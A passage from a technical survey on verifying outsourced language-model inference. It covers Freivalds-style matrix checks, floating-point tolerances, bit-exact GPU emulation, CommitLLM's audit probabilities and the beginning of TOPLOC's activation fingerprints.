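The nonlinear steps use floating point, so the noise problem returns. If the laptop and the provider's GPU differed in the last digit, the next input could round to a different integer, and an honest provider would fail the check. Maverick therefore builds these steps only from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, in a fixed order. The floating-point standard IEEE 754 prescribes a single correct result for each of these operations. Maverick avoids library functions such as exponentials because their results vary between machines.

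For the products, Maverick converts the weights to 8-bit integers, with a separate scale for each row of a matrix. It chooses a new scale for every input vector so that no sum can exceed half of its prime of about two billion. For instance, if the absolute values of the integer weights in the largest row add up to 200,000, the inputs may range from about −5,000 to 5,000. Because the numbers return to floating point after each product, they don't grow from layer to layer, and a 31-bit prime is enough for any depth. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4.

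Merbaum and colleagues measured generation speed on a laptop without a separate GPU and on a desktop with a 16 GB GPU. Both machines connected to the provider's servers over a 1 Gb/s link.

| Model | Laptop | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8 tokens per second | 18 tokens per second |
| Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | 7 to 15 | 24 to 33 |

For Qwen3-32B, Maverick is 81 to 270 times faster than running the model locally. This comparison inflates Maverick's advantage, because the model doesn't fit in either machine's memory and the local software had to keep reading it from disk. The laptop needed close to an hour for 128 tokens.

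The absolute speeds are good enough for a conversation if the network is fast. The provider sends about 13.8 MB for each token of Qwen3-32B, which takes 0.12 seconds at 1 Gb/s, and the laptop takes 8.5 milliseconds to check it. A 1,000-token answer requires downloading almost 14 GB. On a 100 Mb/s home connection, the speed would fall below one token per second. The laptop also has to download the outputs for every token of the prompt before it can show a verified first word, which would take nearly two minutes for a 1,000-token prompt at the tested speed.

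Llama 4 is much larger but needs less data per token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The desktop halves the traffic for Qwen3-32B by doing 71 of the 256 matrix products in the layers on its own. It can also process the prompt on its own GPU, which produces the first token 7 to 11 times sooner than the local software does.

### Reused challenges and storage

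In these speed tests, the verifier prepared its combined rows in advance and reused them for all requests, much as Slalom's enclave does, instead of drawing a new challenge for every token. The rows therefore had to stay secret. This setup needs little storage. For Qwen3-32B, the laptop keeps 1.65 GB, of which the check vectors and scales take only 84 MB. Most of the rest is the table that turns tokens into vectors. For Llama 4, it keeps 3.3 GB, although the weights take about 400 GB.

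The error-correcting code helps when the verifier replaces its challenges, for instance after catching the provider cheating. Merbaum and colleagues tested this on the desktop by replacing the challenges after every request. Maverick took about 1.5 seconds and did the work in the background. The standard method has to read all 32 GB of weights and took more than seven seconds, which delayed short requests. But Maverick's encoded matrices take up 256 GB of disk space, eight times as much as the weights. A user with that much space could easily store the weights but lacks a processor that can run them at a useful speed.

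The probability of catching a wrong result doesn't depend on the provider's computing power, as long as the provider fixes its results before it learns the challenge. The user needs either public weights or trustworthy check data for them, so a company that keeps its model secret cannot simply offer this service.

### Hiding the prompt

Maverick can also hide the prompt and the answer from the provider. It makes each mask by adding about 150 randomly chosen columns of a fixed public matrix, each with a random multiplier. The product of W with every column is already stored in a table, so the verifier can remove a mask with about 150 additions of stored vectors instead of computing a full product for each mask, as Slalom's verifier must. The secrecy depends on the unproven assumption that such sums look random to anyone who doesn't know which columns went into them, which is a form of "learning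 parity with noise".

*Slalom at the Carnival*, by Bruhns and co-authors, was an earlier attempt to reduce the work of making Slalom's masks. It formed each mask by adding up a random selection from a small set of vectors that the provider knew. Merbaum and colleagues point out that the provider can project the masked input onto the directions orthogonal to all of those vectors, which removes the mask but keeps part of the input. If an input has 8,192 entries and the set holds 256 vectors, the provider learns 7,936 independent linear combinations of the entries.

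With hidden inputs, the provider has to wait after each result while the verifier unmasks it and prepares the next input. Qwen3-32B needs 257 round trips per token, which would take at least 2.6 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, so this mode is practical only inside a data centre. There, a trusted GPU can pass work to an untrusted one beside it, as in Slalom. With two linked H200 GPUs, Maverick generated 18 to 22 tokens per second from the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

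*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) instead divides trust between two servers. The user sends requests to both, and neither learns anything about the query unless they cooperate. The user checks the result with information that the model's owner publishes along with the weights. The servers do no more work than for ordinary inference, and the protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier private system that didn't verify its results. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the user stores 179 MB, while the model itself takes up 140 GB.

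Merbaum and colleagues concede that this is far less storage than Maverick needs for its precomputed tables. They object that Gupta and colleagues' method needs a trusted party for setup, and that its check is secure only against providers with limited computing power. For most users, the harder condition to meet is probably finding two providers that run the same model and can be relied on not to share data.

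### When the matrices are too small

Delegating a matrix product saves time only if the matrices are large enough. A processor reads 2n² numbers to multiply two n × n matrices directly. Freivalds' check with a new random vector needs far fewer multiplications but reads 3n² numbers, because it also needs the claimed result. For small n, a processor spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, so the extra reads outweigh the saved multiplications.

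Merbaum and colleagues measured where Maverick breaks even. The table gives times in milliseconds on one CPU thread for a square matrix times a vector:

| Width of the matrix | Computing the product | Checking it | Checking it and hiding the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 8.24 | 0.91 | 1.56 |
| 16,384 | 135.12 | 3.95 | 7.27 |

Delegating a matrix product and checking the result starts to save the user work when the matrix is about 1,000 numbers wide. If the user also hides the input, the savings start at a width somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000. The main weight matrices of large language models are several thousand numbers wide, so delegating their products saves work. For a very small model, the user would do better to compute the products locally.

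## Freivalds' test on real GPUs: measured cost and the errors it cannot see

Slalom and Maverick can require exact results because the provider multiplies integers. Most providers serve their models in floating point, usually bf16, and would have to change their engines to multiply integers. A verifier can still apply Freivalds' check to floating-point products, but A(Br) and Cr then differ slightly even when the provider is honest, because the provider rounds every entry of C and the verifier rounds its own sums when it computes the two vectors.

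The verifier therefore accepts C if no entry of A(Br) − Cr is larger than a tolerance ε. This weakens the guarantee, because the chance of catching an error now depends on its size, and a passed check shows only that C is close to AB. In exact arithmetic, the check is as likely to catch a 50 miscomputed as 51 as a 50 miscomputed as 5,000.

### The Gaussian variant

Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, worked out how the chance of missing an error depends on its size. They draw the entries of r from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) instead of from zeros and ones. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then passes with probability zero, because an error in column j escapes only if r_j takes one particular value, and any single value has probability zero under a continuous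 distribution.

For floating point, let D = AB − C again. Entry i of Dr is the sum of the errors in row i, each multiplied by its own random number. A sum of independent normal numbers is also normal, so this entry has mean 0 and standard deviation

σ_i = √(D_i1² + D_i2² + ... + D_in²).

The wrong product passes only if every entry of Dr lies between −ε and ε. If σ is the largest of the σ_i, the probability of this is at most

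2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. With k independent vectors, the bound is raised to the power k. For a single wrong entry, σ is simply the size of the error, and the formula gives these values:

| Error divided by tolerance | Passes one run | Passes 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | about 10^−42 |
| 10 | 8% | about 10^−22 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.05% |
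| 1/2 | 95% | 39% |
| 1/5 | 99.99994% | 99.999% |

Repeating the test is very effective against large errors but nearly useless against small ones. To detect an error one fifth the size of the tolerance ε, the verifier must draw an r_j beyond ±5, which takes about 1.7 million runs on average. An error one tenth the size of ε takes more than 10^22 runs. If the random entries are only zeros and ones, no number of runs is enough, because the error adds either 0 or its own size to the difference, and both are below ε.

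Extra runs also make false positives more likely. An honest C contains rounding errors, and r multiplies them as it does any other error. If the verifier keeps drawing vectors, the difference for an honest C will eventually exceed ε, and the verifier will have to widen the tolerance.

### The cost on three chips

In April 2026, Veit timed an open-source implementation of the check on an Apple M5 laptop chip and two data-centre GPUs, the AMD MI300X and the NVIDIA H100. The table shows the time for the check as a percentage of the time for the matrix product, for n × n matrices in fp32 with k = 10 random vectors. The second column is the share expected from counting multiplications, 3k/n.

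| n | Expected from the count | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 27.8% | 330% | 185% |
| 2,048 | 1.5% | 16.6% | 87.1% | 42.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.73% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| 8,192 | 0.37% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| 16,384 | 0.18% | 0.92% | 1.25% | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | 0.09% | not measured | 0.59% | 0.48% |

On the H100, the check takes about five times as long as expected from the count at the largest size and over 60 times as long at the smallest. The difference comes from the shape of the matrices. A GPU multiplies two large square matrices near its top speed because it uses each number it fetches from memory thousands of times. When it multiplies an n × n matrix by ten random vectors, it uses each entry of the matrix only ten times, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time while data is fetched, as they are during decode. The delay matters more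 on faster GPUs because they finish the square product sooner.

Veit's program reduces the waiting by processing the ten vectors together as the columns of one n × 10 matrix. Testing them one at a time takes the same number of multiplications but goes through every matrix ten times, which raises the overhead on the H100 from 8% to 55% at n = 4,096 and from 182% to 1,312% at n = 1,024. Across all chips and sizes, batching made the check 3 to 17 times faster. Batching doesn't affect the guarantee, since the ten vectors are still independent.

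The check takes a larger share of the product's time in bf16. At n = 32,768 it takes 1.55% on the MI300X and 2.69% on the H100. Both GPUs have special units for low-precision matrix products (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores), which speed up the large product far more than the thin ones. Veit extrapolates that the H100 would get below 1% only at a width of about 131,000. The weight matrices of large language models are more often around 8,192 wide, and at that width the same scaling gives an overhead of about 11%.

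These figures are for a verifier that draws new vectors for every product. A verifier that has stored r^T W in advance doesn't need to read the weight matrix, so its check should be faster. Veit's company, Ashiba Compute, advertises an overhead of roughly 0.4% for a 4,096-wide fp16 product on an H100. This is hard to reconcile with the 8.1% Veit measured in fp32 at that width, and it is even lower than the check's share of the multiplications.

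### What the check caught

Veit also changed a single entry in correct fp32 products and ran the check with 20 random vectors, 40 times for each size of error. The check never caught errors of a tenth or half of the tolerance on any of the three chips. When the error equalled the tolerance, the check caught it in 60% of the trials on the M5 and 82% on each of the two GPUs. It caught every error that was at least 1.5 times the tolerance.

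This curve is steeper than the Gaussian formula for one entry predicts, probably because Veit compares the tolerance with the norm of the whole difference, which averages over many random numbers. With larger matrices, the check caught only about half of the errors exactly as large as the tolerance. Veit attributes the drop to chance, but it looks too big for that with 40 trials on each GPU. The check still caught none of the errors half as large as the tolerance and all of those 1.5 times as large.

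The check produced no false positives on 500 honest products, which shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, nearly four out of five honest passes through Qwen3-32B would raise at least one alarm, because each pass contains 257 products with weight matrices. Alpay and Başaran (2026) give stronger evidence in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. They checked 139,264 honest products on an RTX 5090 while heating the chip from 45 to 80 °C and overloading its power supply, and none exceeded the alarm threshold.

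### How wide the tolerance must be

A tolerance equal to the largest mathematically possible rounding error would be far too loose, because that worst case occurs only if all n rounding errors in a sum have the same sign. In practice they mostly cancel, and their total grows roughly with √n instead of n, which makes it about 90 times smaller for n = 8,192. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors in transformers on four types of GPU and found them 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds.

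Statistical estimates can also be too generous. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) examines a similar test used to catch hardware faults in matrix products. An earlier statistical method set thresholds at 160 to 4,200 times the actual rounding error. The paper's method, which estimates the variance of the difference, lowers this to 7 to 20 times.

Alpay and Başaran measure the difference for honestly computed products by dividing the largest entry of A(Br) − Cr by the largest entry of Cr, and they set the tolerance at three times the highest value they observe. The difference was about 0.02% in fp16, a 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits than bf16. In bf16 it was 0.15 to 0.18%, which puts the tolerance at about 0.5%. Matrix size had little effect between n = 2,048 and n = 16,384. A second type of GPU gave the same values and a third gave values up to 26% higher, so a verifier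 probably doesn't need a very different tolerance for each machine, at least among similar NVIDIA chips.

### Can 4-bit weights hide in the noise?

A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.3691 in bf16, which is off by 0.2%. If a provider instead stores it as a 4-bit integer, with 15 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, the nearest level is 3/7, or 0.4286, which is off by 16%.

If the weights in a whole matrix are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the levels are 1/7 apart, the rounding errors are spread evenly between −1/14 and 1/14. The typical error is therefore 1/14 of the typical weight, or about 7%. Real weights are closer to a bell curve, where most values are small compared with the largest one, so the error rises to about 12% if each group of 128 weights shares a scale.

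The weights and their quantization errors are multiplied by the same inputs. If the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the outputs are off by about the same percentage as the weights. A good quantization method rounds the weights in a way that reduces the effect on the outputs, so the actual output error may be smaller.

By the same reasoning, rounding each output of an honest bf16 product to eight significant binary digits causes a typical error of 0.15%, close to what Alpay and Başaran measured. Most of the honest noise in their test therefore seems to come from this last rounding step, not from the order of the additions. If the provider sent its products in fp32, before this step, the check could use a much tighter tolerance, but the provider would have to send twice as much data.

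The table compares several cases with a tolerance of 0.5%:

| What the provider does | Difference in the outputs | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes honestly in bf16 | 0.15 to 0.18% | measured | accepted |
| Uses 4-bit integer weights | 7 to 12% | derived | caught |
| Uses fp8 weights (8-bit floating point) | about 2.5% | derived | caught |
| Uses 8-bit integer weights | 0.4 to 0.9% | derived | borderline |
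| Changes the weights so that outputs move by 0.3% | 0.3% | derived | accepted |

The check should easily catch 4-bit weights, which produce a difference at least 14 times the tolerance. Eight-bit integer weights are harder to catch. They take half the memory of bf16 weights, and a careful provider that gives each small group of weights its own scale might stay within the tolerance. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model could also pass if its outputs stay close enough to the original's.

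Alpay and Başaran measured almost the same noise for fp8 products as for bf16 ones, but their verifier presumably started from matrices that were already in fp8. A verifier that holds the original bf16 weights would also measure the error from converting them to fp8, so the result probably doesn't show that fp8 weights can go undetected too.

Errors in single entries are much harder to detect than errors spread over the whole matrix. In a row of 8,192 entries with random signs, the verifier's sum is only about √8192, or 90, times as large as a typical entry, so a tolerance of 0.5% of that sum is 45% of an entry. A provider could therefore change one number in each row by nearly half its usual size and pass. If it changes all 8,192 entries by random amounts, the errors add up the same way the entries do, so the verifier detects an average change of more than 0.5%.

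### Deliberate errors within the tolerance

A provider could also choose small errors that push the model towards a different answer. Yao and colleagues tested this on four models, including Qwen3-8B. Their attacker knows the thresholds and adds a small change after each operation, using gradients to find the most harmful one. With thresholds based on measured errors, the attack never succeeded, even when they made the thresholds three times looser. With worst-case bounds, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. They also found that small permitted changes don't naturally build up from one operation to the next.

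The result is encouraging, but it applies to fp32, which keeps 16 more binary digits than bf16, so the permitted changes in a bf16 model can be thousands of times larger. Yao and colleagues also compare individual entries with a recomputation, while Freivalds' check compares only sums, which allows a larger change in any one entry. An attack that fails in their system might therefore still succeed against Freivalds' check on a bf16 model.

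The tolerance limits the provider only if the provider fixes the claimed product C before learning the random vector r. Alpay and Başaran demonstrated this by changing a product by 50% of its norm in a direction that the test could not detect with an r known in advance. The measured difference was 0.024%, which is normal for an honestly computed fp16 product. When they instead derived r from a hash of the altered output, the difference rose to 64%.

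### Removing the tolerance

To catch smaller errors, a verifier has to remove the noise. One way is to have the provider compute its products with integers, as in Slalom and Maverick.

The other way is to reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, showed in March 2026 that an ordinary CPU can do this for NVIDIA's tensor cores. These units multiply small blocks of 16 × 16 numbers and add the results to a running total. NVIDIA doesn't fully document the order of the additions or the rounding, so Badash and colleagues inferred them from the outputs for specially chosen inputs:

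- **Order of addition.** They gave some positions very large numbers that cancel out and the other positions very small ones. If the hardware adds the large numbers among themselves first, they cancel and the small ones survive. If it adds a small number while a large one is still in the sum, the small one is lost. By trying every group of positions, they found that the A100 adds the running total and the first eight products together, and then the other eight. The H100 adds all 16 products and the total in one step.
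- **Precision.** They added 1, −1 and a tiny third number, and made the third number smaller until it disappeared. The A100 keeps 24 bits during the addition and the H100 keeps 25.
- **Rounding.** They used numbers just above and just below the last bit that the hardware keeps. The tensor cores cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Further tests cover extremely small numbers and when the hardware normalizes results. Badash and colleagues used all the test results to build simulators of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs (Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace), covering fp16, bf16 and fp8. The simulators' output matched the hardware's bit for bit on 100,000 random 16 × 16 products.

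The simulation takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, while a modern GPU takes less than a millisecond. A model with 8 billion parameters has as many weights as about 480 such matrices, so replaying its weight products for a text of 4,096 tokens would take between six and seven hours.

Exact reproduction also can't be combined with Freivalds' shortcut, because rounding makes A(Br) and (AB)r differ. The verifier has to recompute entries of C directly, but it can pick a few at random after the provider has committed to its inputs and results. At the speed above, each entry takes about three microseconds. Four-bit weights would change the bits of nearly every entry, and 8-bit integer weights those of roughly half, so a few dozen entries would be enough to detect either. These exact spot checks catch 8-bit weights that a check with a tolerance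 might miss, though they would almost certainly miss a single altered entry.

Hawkeye doesn't cover attention or chips from other makers. Khattak and Mikaitis had already built similar simulators in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) and compared them with real GPUs on 10 million random values. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends that work to AMD.

A simulator also has to follow the software, which decides how to cut a large product into small blocks and in which order to add them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) describes an emulator that does this. It runs on a CPU and predicts the intermediate results of a transformer, including those of attention, on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, validated it on a full pass through all 36 layers of Qwen 3 4B. NVIDIA's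 chips use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials, so the emulator looks up their results in tables that Cankaya recorded from the hardware. One of these tables takes up 4 GB.

To use such an emulator, the verifier must know the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, the attention implementation and how the provider split the model across GPUs. These rarely change while a service is running, but the batch size changes, so the provider has to record that one number for each forward pass. The provider can keep its normal kernels instead of switching to slower batch-invariant ones.

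Cankaya found that unmodified engines gave identical bits whenever all these conditions were the same, even on different cards of the same type. Some kernels for integer-quantized models were exceptions because their parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Recording the settings cannot make those results repeatable, so a verifier would still need a tolerance for them.

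## CommitLLM: auditing a language model with secret test vectors

CommitLLM lets the provider keep the output of every matrix product, which Maverick's provider has to send to the user. The provider answers as usual and adds a short receipt that commits it to the whole computation. If the user later asks for an audit, the provider reveals a few parts of the computation, and the user checks them on an ordinary CPU.

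Federico Carrone, Diego Kingston, Manuel Puebla and Mauro Toscano presented CommitLLM in April 2026. The protocol is a joint project of the software company LambdaClass and the University of Buenos Aires's Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems. Its developers present it as a compromise between statistical fingerprints, which a provider may be able to fool, and full proofs, which require too much computation for everyday use. It works for models with public weights.

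### From key to audit

The protocol has four stages:

1. **Setup.** The verifier draws a secret random vector r for each of eight families of weight matrices: four in the attention part of a layer, three in the part that follows, and the one that produces the logits. For every matrix W it computes and stores v = r^T W, as in the precomputed version of Freivalds' check.
2. **Commitment.** The provider runs the model and returns the receipt. This binds it to the activations, the KV cache, the prompt, the server's settings, the number of tokens and the random numbers it used for sampling.
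3. **Challenge.** The verifier names some token positions and layers, and the provider opens the data for them.
4. **Verification.** The verifier compares the opened data with the receipt and then checks the computation.

Matrices of the same family have the same shape in every layer, so they can share r, but each needs its own v. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this adds up to about 6.4 million stored numbers.

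The verifier also keeps the root of a Merkle tree over the weights. Such a tree hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. To show that an item belongs to the tree, the provider supplies one extra hash per level. The verifier can therefore confirm the vector for a given token without storing the table of all 128,256 vectors. If each vector is one item, the proof takes 17 hashes.

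Within an opened layer, the verifier tests the query, key and value products with its secret vectors. It recomputes attention from the opened KV cache and compares the result with the provider's committed result. If the two are close enough, it continues from the provider's numbers instead of its own, so that a small difference in attention doesn't make the later exact checks fail. It then tests the other four products and recomputes the nonlinear steps. After the last layer, it checks the logits and repeats the token selection.

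| Part of the computation | Check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Products with weight matrices | Freivalds' check with secret vectors | correct, except with negligible probability |
| Integer conversions, supported nonlinear steps | exact recomputation | correct |
| Attention | recomputation with a tolerance | approximately correct |
| KV cache of earlier tokens | random sample, or everything in a deep audit | probably correct |
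| Choice of the token | repetition with the recorded random numbers | consistent with the logits and settings |

The last check would expose a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug. The receipt stops the provider from changing the recorded random numbers afterwards, but a provider that picks them itself could generate several answers and keep the one it prefers. The customer can prevent this by supplying the seed.

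### Why 8-bit integers make the check exact

The prototype runs models in a format called W8A8, in which both weights and activations are 8-bit integers. Each group of integers has a scale, a factor that converts them back to ordinary numbers. Slalom and Maverick also use integers, but a provider has to adopt integers only for the check. Many providers already serve W8A8 models because these models take half the memory of bf16 ones.

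A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384. The longest sums in Llama 70B have 28,672 terms, so no total can exceed about 470 million. A 32-bit integer holds values up to 2.1 billion, so the GPU never has to round or cut off a sum, and the verifier can check for exact equality. If a provider secretly uses 4-bit weights, or changes one entry by 1, the product almost certainly fails the check.

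After each product, the provider multiplies the integers by their scales, applies the nonlinear steps in floating point, and rounds the result to 8-bit integers for the next product. A small floating-point difference can change the rounded integer (36.49 rounds to 36, but 36.51 rounds to 37), so the verifier has to repeat the provider's operations exactly, as in Maverick. This is feasible for steps that treat each number separately. LambdaClass's verifier supports exact recomputation only for certain operations and rejects a computation that uses any others.

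The matrix that produces the logits can be an exception, because vLLM's *INT8 W8A8*, a guide to making models in this format, leaves it unquantized. If a provider follows the guide, the logits come from a floating-point product, so the check on them needs a tolerance. At temperature 0, the verifier then can't always tell which of two almost equally likely tokens the model should have chosen.

### The tolerance for attention

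Attention stays in 16-bit floating point, so checking it still requires a tolerance. LambdaClass measured how far the verifier's recomputation differs from the GPU's result after rounding both to 8-bit integers. With contexts longer than 1,000 tokens, the largest difference in any entry was 8 integer steps for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. More than 99.8% of entries differed by at most one step, which leaves about eight larger differences in a vector of 4,096 entries.

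The integers run from −128 to 127, so nine steps are 7% of the largest possible value. But if the entries follow a bell curve and the largest is 127, a typical entry is about 30, and a verifier that accepted differences of up to nine steps would let the provider shift every entry by almost a third of its usual size. If the verifier instead required 99.8% of the entries to lie within one step, as in the honest runs, the provider could still shift nearly every entry by about 3% of its usual size.

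That may be enough to let a provider skip some work. In a long text, attention often gives many earlier tokens almost no weight. If a provider leaves out tokens that together receive 0.5% of the weight, most entries will probably move by less than one step. The answer would hardly change, but the customer would pay for a full context and get a shortened one. The verifier might still detect this by counting the entries that are off by exactly one step, since omitting tokens would raise that count above what an honest provider would produce.

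Deliberate steering is harder to rule out. An attacker could slightly change the attention output in every layer. Yao and colleagues' attacks failed within fp32 tolerances, but one integer step is far larger than those tolerances.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) presents VeriAttn, a system in which the GPU does most of the attention work and a trusted hardware enclave checks the results, as Slalom does for other layers. A simple split between the two would be slow. During prefill, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the data to transfer grows with the square of the text's length. During decode, the enclave would have to fetch the same cached keys and values repeatedly. VeriAttn therefore keeps part of the KV cache on the GPU and part in the enclave, and overlaps the stages of prefill. Unlike CommitLLM, it requires special hardware.

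### Earlier tokens

To recompute attention for the thousandth token, the verifier needs the keys and values of the 999 tokens before it. The receipt shows that the provider hasn't changed them since committing to them, but they may have been wrong from the start.

Fully checking the earlier entries requires going back through the whole text. For example, the key of token 500 in layer 40 depends on the output of layer 39 for that token, which depends on attention over the first 499 tokens, and so on down to the first layer. The routine audit therefore checks only a sample of these entries.

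If a provider falsifies the cache entries of three tokens out of 1,000 to steer the answer, an audit of 20 random positions has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. If the provider falsifies 100 positions, the chance is about 88%. The routine audit is therefore likely to catch a cache that is wrong throughout, for instance because a different model produced it, but likely to miss a few well-chosen changes.

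A deep audit opens all of the earlier state in the requested layers. If it covers every layer, attention is the only inexact part left.

### The chance of finding an altered layer

A full check of one token covers all 80 layers of Llama 70B, but the routine audit covers only ten. If the provider has altered one layer and the verifier draws the ten at random, the audit of one token includes the altered layer with probability 10/80, or 12.5%. If the verifier audits 20 tokens and makes a new draw for each, it catches the provider with probability 1 − 0.875^20, or about 93%.

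When several layers are wrong, the chance of missing all of them falls faster. *Seal, Then Sample* gives the general formula for a sample without repeats. If b of M layers are wrong and the verifier draws s of them, it misses every bad layer with probability

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For M = 80 and s = 10, this gives:

| Layers skipped | Share of the layers' computation saved | Caught with one token | Caught with 20 tokens |
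|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 12.5% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 23.6% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 42.0% | 99.998% |
| 8 | 10% | 67.4% | over 99.9999% |

The audit will quickly catch a provider that skips enough layers to save a worthwhile amount of money, and a provider that quantizes the whole model fails on the first token. The numbers are for a provider that cheats on every token. If it alters one layer for only half of the tokens, 20 random checks catch it about 72% of the time.

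They also assume a separate random draw of layers for each token. LambdaClass describes a challenge as a choice of token positions and a "layer range", which may mean a block of neighbouring layers that applies to all the chosen tokens. In that case, the 20 tokens share a single draw, and the chance of catching one altered layer stays at about 12.5% however many tokens the verifier adds. *Seal, Then Sample* warns against the same mistake of counting one sample as several separate draws when several requests share it.

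A block of neighbouring layers would have another weakness. Of the 71 possible blocks of ten in an 80-layer model, ten include any given layer in the middle, but only one includes the first layer. If the verifier picks among the 71 at random, it has a 1.4% chance per draw of finding a change in the first layer, or 25% over 20 draws. A provider that knew this would cheat in the first or last layer. Dividing the model into eight fixed blocks and drawing one at random would give every layer the same 12.5% chance of being checked per draw. Until the selection rule is clear, the 93% is best treated as what a well-designed audit could achieve.

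The provider also sees the challenge before responding. If it could refuse without consequences, it would refuse whenever the challenge hit an altered layer, and no audit would ever fail. *Seal, Then Sample* leaves it to whoever runs the service to set the penalty for refusing. The safest rule for a customer is to count a missing response as a failed audit.

### Time, memory and data

LambdaClass reports that recording the activations slows generation by about 12 to 14%. This figure excludes building the commitment and completing the receipt, which LambdaClass measures separately and describes as the larger overhead. The prototype does this work before it moves on, so the actual delay is longer. A production version could do it in the background after sending the answer, as long as it finishes the receipt before the verifier issues its challenge.

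The verifier does far less work than the provider. For each token in a layer of Llama 70B, the secret-vector tests take about 162,000 multiplications, while the provider's products take 856 million. Checking ten layers takes about 1.3 milliseconds per token and checking them all takes about 10 milliseconds, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The routine audit of 20 tokens would take 26 milliseconds on a CPU.

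A sampled proof takes far more computation than a CommitLLM audit. In *Seal, Then Sample*, a prover took 1,259 seconds to prove five segments of Llama 2 70B, three of them chosen at random from 161, and the verifier took 46 seconds. Such an audit would miss a single wrong segment 98% of the time, and finding it with 95% confidence would take 160 independent audits. CommitLLM, checking ten random layers per token, would need 23 tokens for the same confidence. But the sampled proof also covers attention, and it can convince outsiders because its verifier needs neither the weights nor a secret.

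The provider's largest expense may be storage. It has to keep the data needed to answer a challenge until the customer can no longer ask for an audit. It can recompute the integer products exactly, but it has to save the attention outputs because recomputing them may give different values. In Llama 70B, these outputs take 8,192 bytes per token in each of its 80 layers. That adds up to 655 KB per token, twice the size of the token's entries in a 16-bit KV cache, or 655 GB for a million tokens. This is only an estimate from the model's dimensions, but it suggests that most providers would delete the data after hours or days, so a customer who became suspicious a month later could no longer order an audit.

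CommitLLM's audits also come later than Maverick's checks, which the user can run on each token before reading it. By the time a CommitLLM audit finds a mistake, the customer has usually read the answer and perhaps acted on it. The audit can still deter a provider that has a reputation or a deposit to lose.

### Which models and servers it fits

Like Maverick, CommitLLM doesn't suit a company that keeps its model secret. Such a company could give the weights to an auditor that both sides trust, but customers would then rely on the auditor's word.

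Even with an open model, the two sides have to agree on one set of integer weights. The recipe in vLLM's guide uses 512 sample texts to set the scales and to round the weights so as to limit output errors. Different sample texts lead to different integers. The guide recommends texts similar to those the model will process, so two honest providers could easily end up with different W8A8 versions of the same model. The verifier's key fits only one version, so the verifier would reject an answer from the other. A provider with its own version would have to publish it, and customers would have to test separately whether it performs as well as the original.

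The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has so far listed results for only three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The attention differences were measured only on the two smaller models, so the tolerance that the 70B model needs is not yet known. The software is under active development, and LambdaClass is writing a formal description of the protocol in the proof checker Lean.

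The need for an 8-bit integer format may be CommitLLM's most serious practical limit. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats*, vLLM can run W8A8 integer models on four generations of NVIDIA chips, up to the H100 and H200, and on several AMD chips. It can't run them on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB300, because it lacks suitable kernels. Red Hat recommends 8- or 4-bit floating point for those chips instead. Matrix products in these formats are floating-point sums, so Freivalds' check would again need a tolerance.

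## TOPLOC: fingerprints made from the largest activations

In TOPLOC, the provider runs the model in ordinary floating point and sends a short fingerprint of its largest activations along with the answer. The verifier runs the same text through the model and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. Because TOPLOC doesn't check individual matrix products, it doesn't need an integer format, unlike CommitLLM.

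Ong and colleagues presented TOPLOC at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Most of them work at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models partly on computers contributed by strangers and needs to know whether they did the work. TOPLOC's fingerprint is a locality-sensitive hash, a short code that stays similar when its input changes slightly.

### Why large activations survive the noise

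A bf16 number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent gives the power of two just below the number's size, and the mantissa gives its place between that power and the next, in 128 steps. For example, 5.5 has an exponent of 2, because the power of two just below it is 4 = 2², and a mantissa of 48, because it is 48/128 of the way from 4 to 8. If rounding raises the number by one step, the mantissa becomes 49 and the exponent stays the same. Anyone who compares the exponents and mantissas can see that the two versions are only one step apart, which a cryptographic hash would hide.

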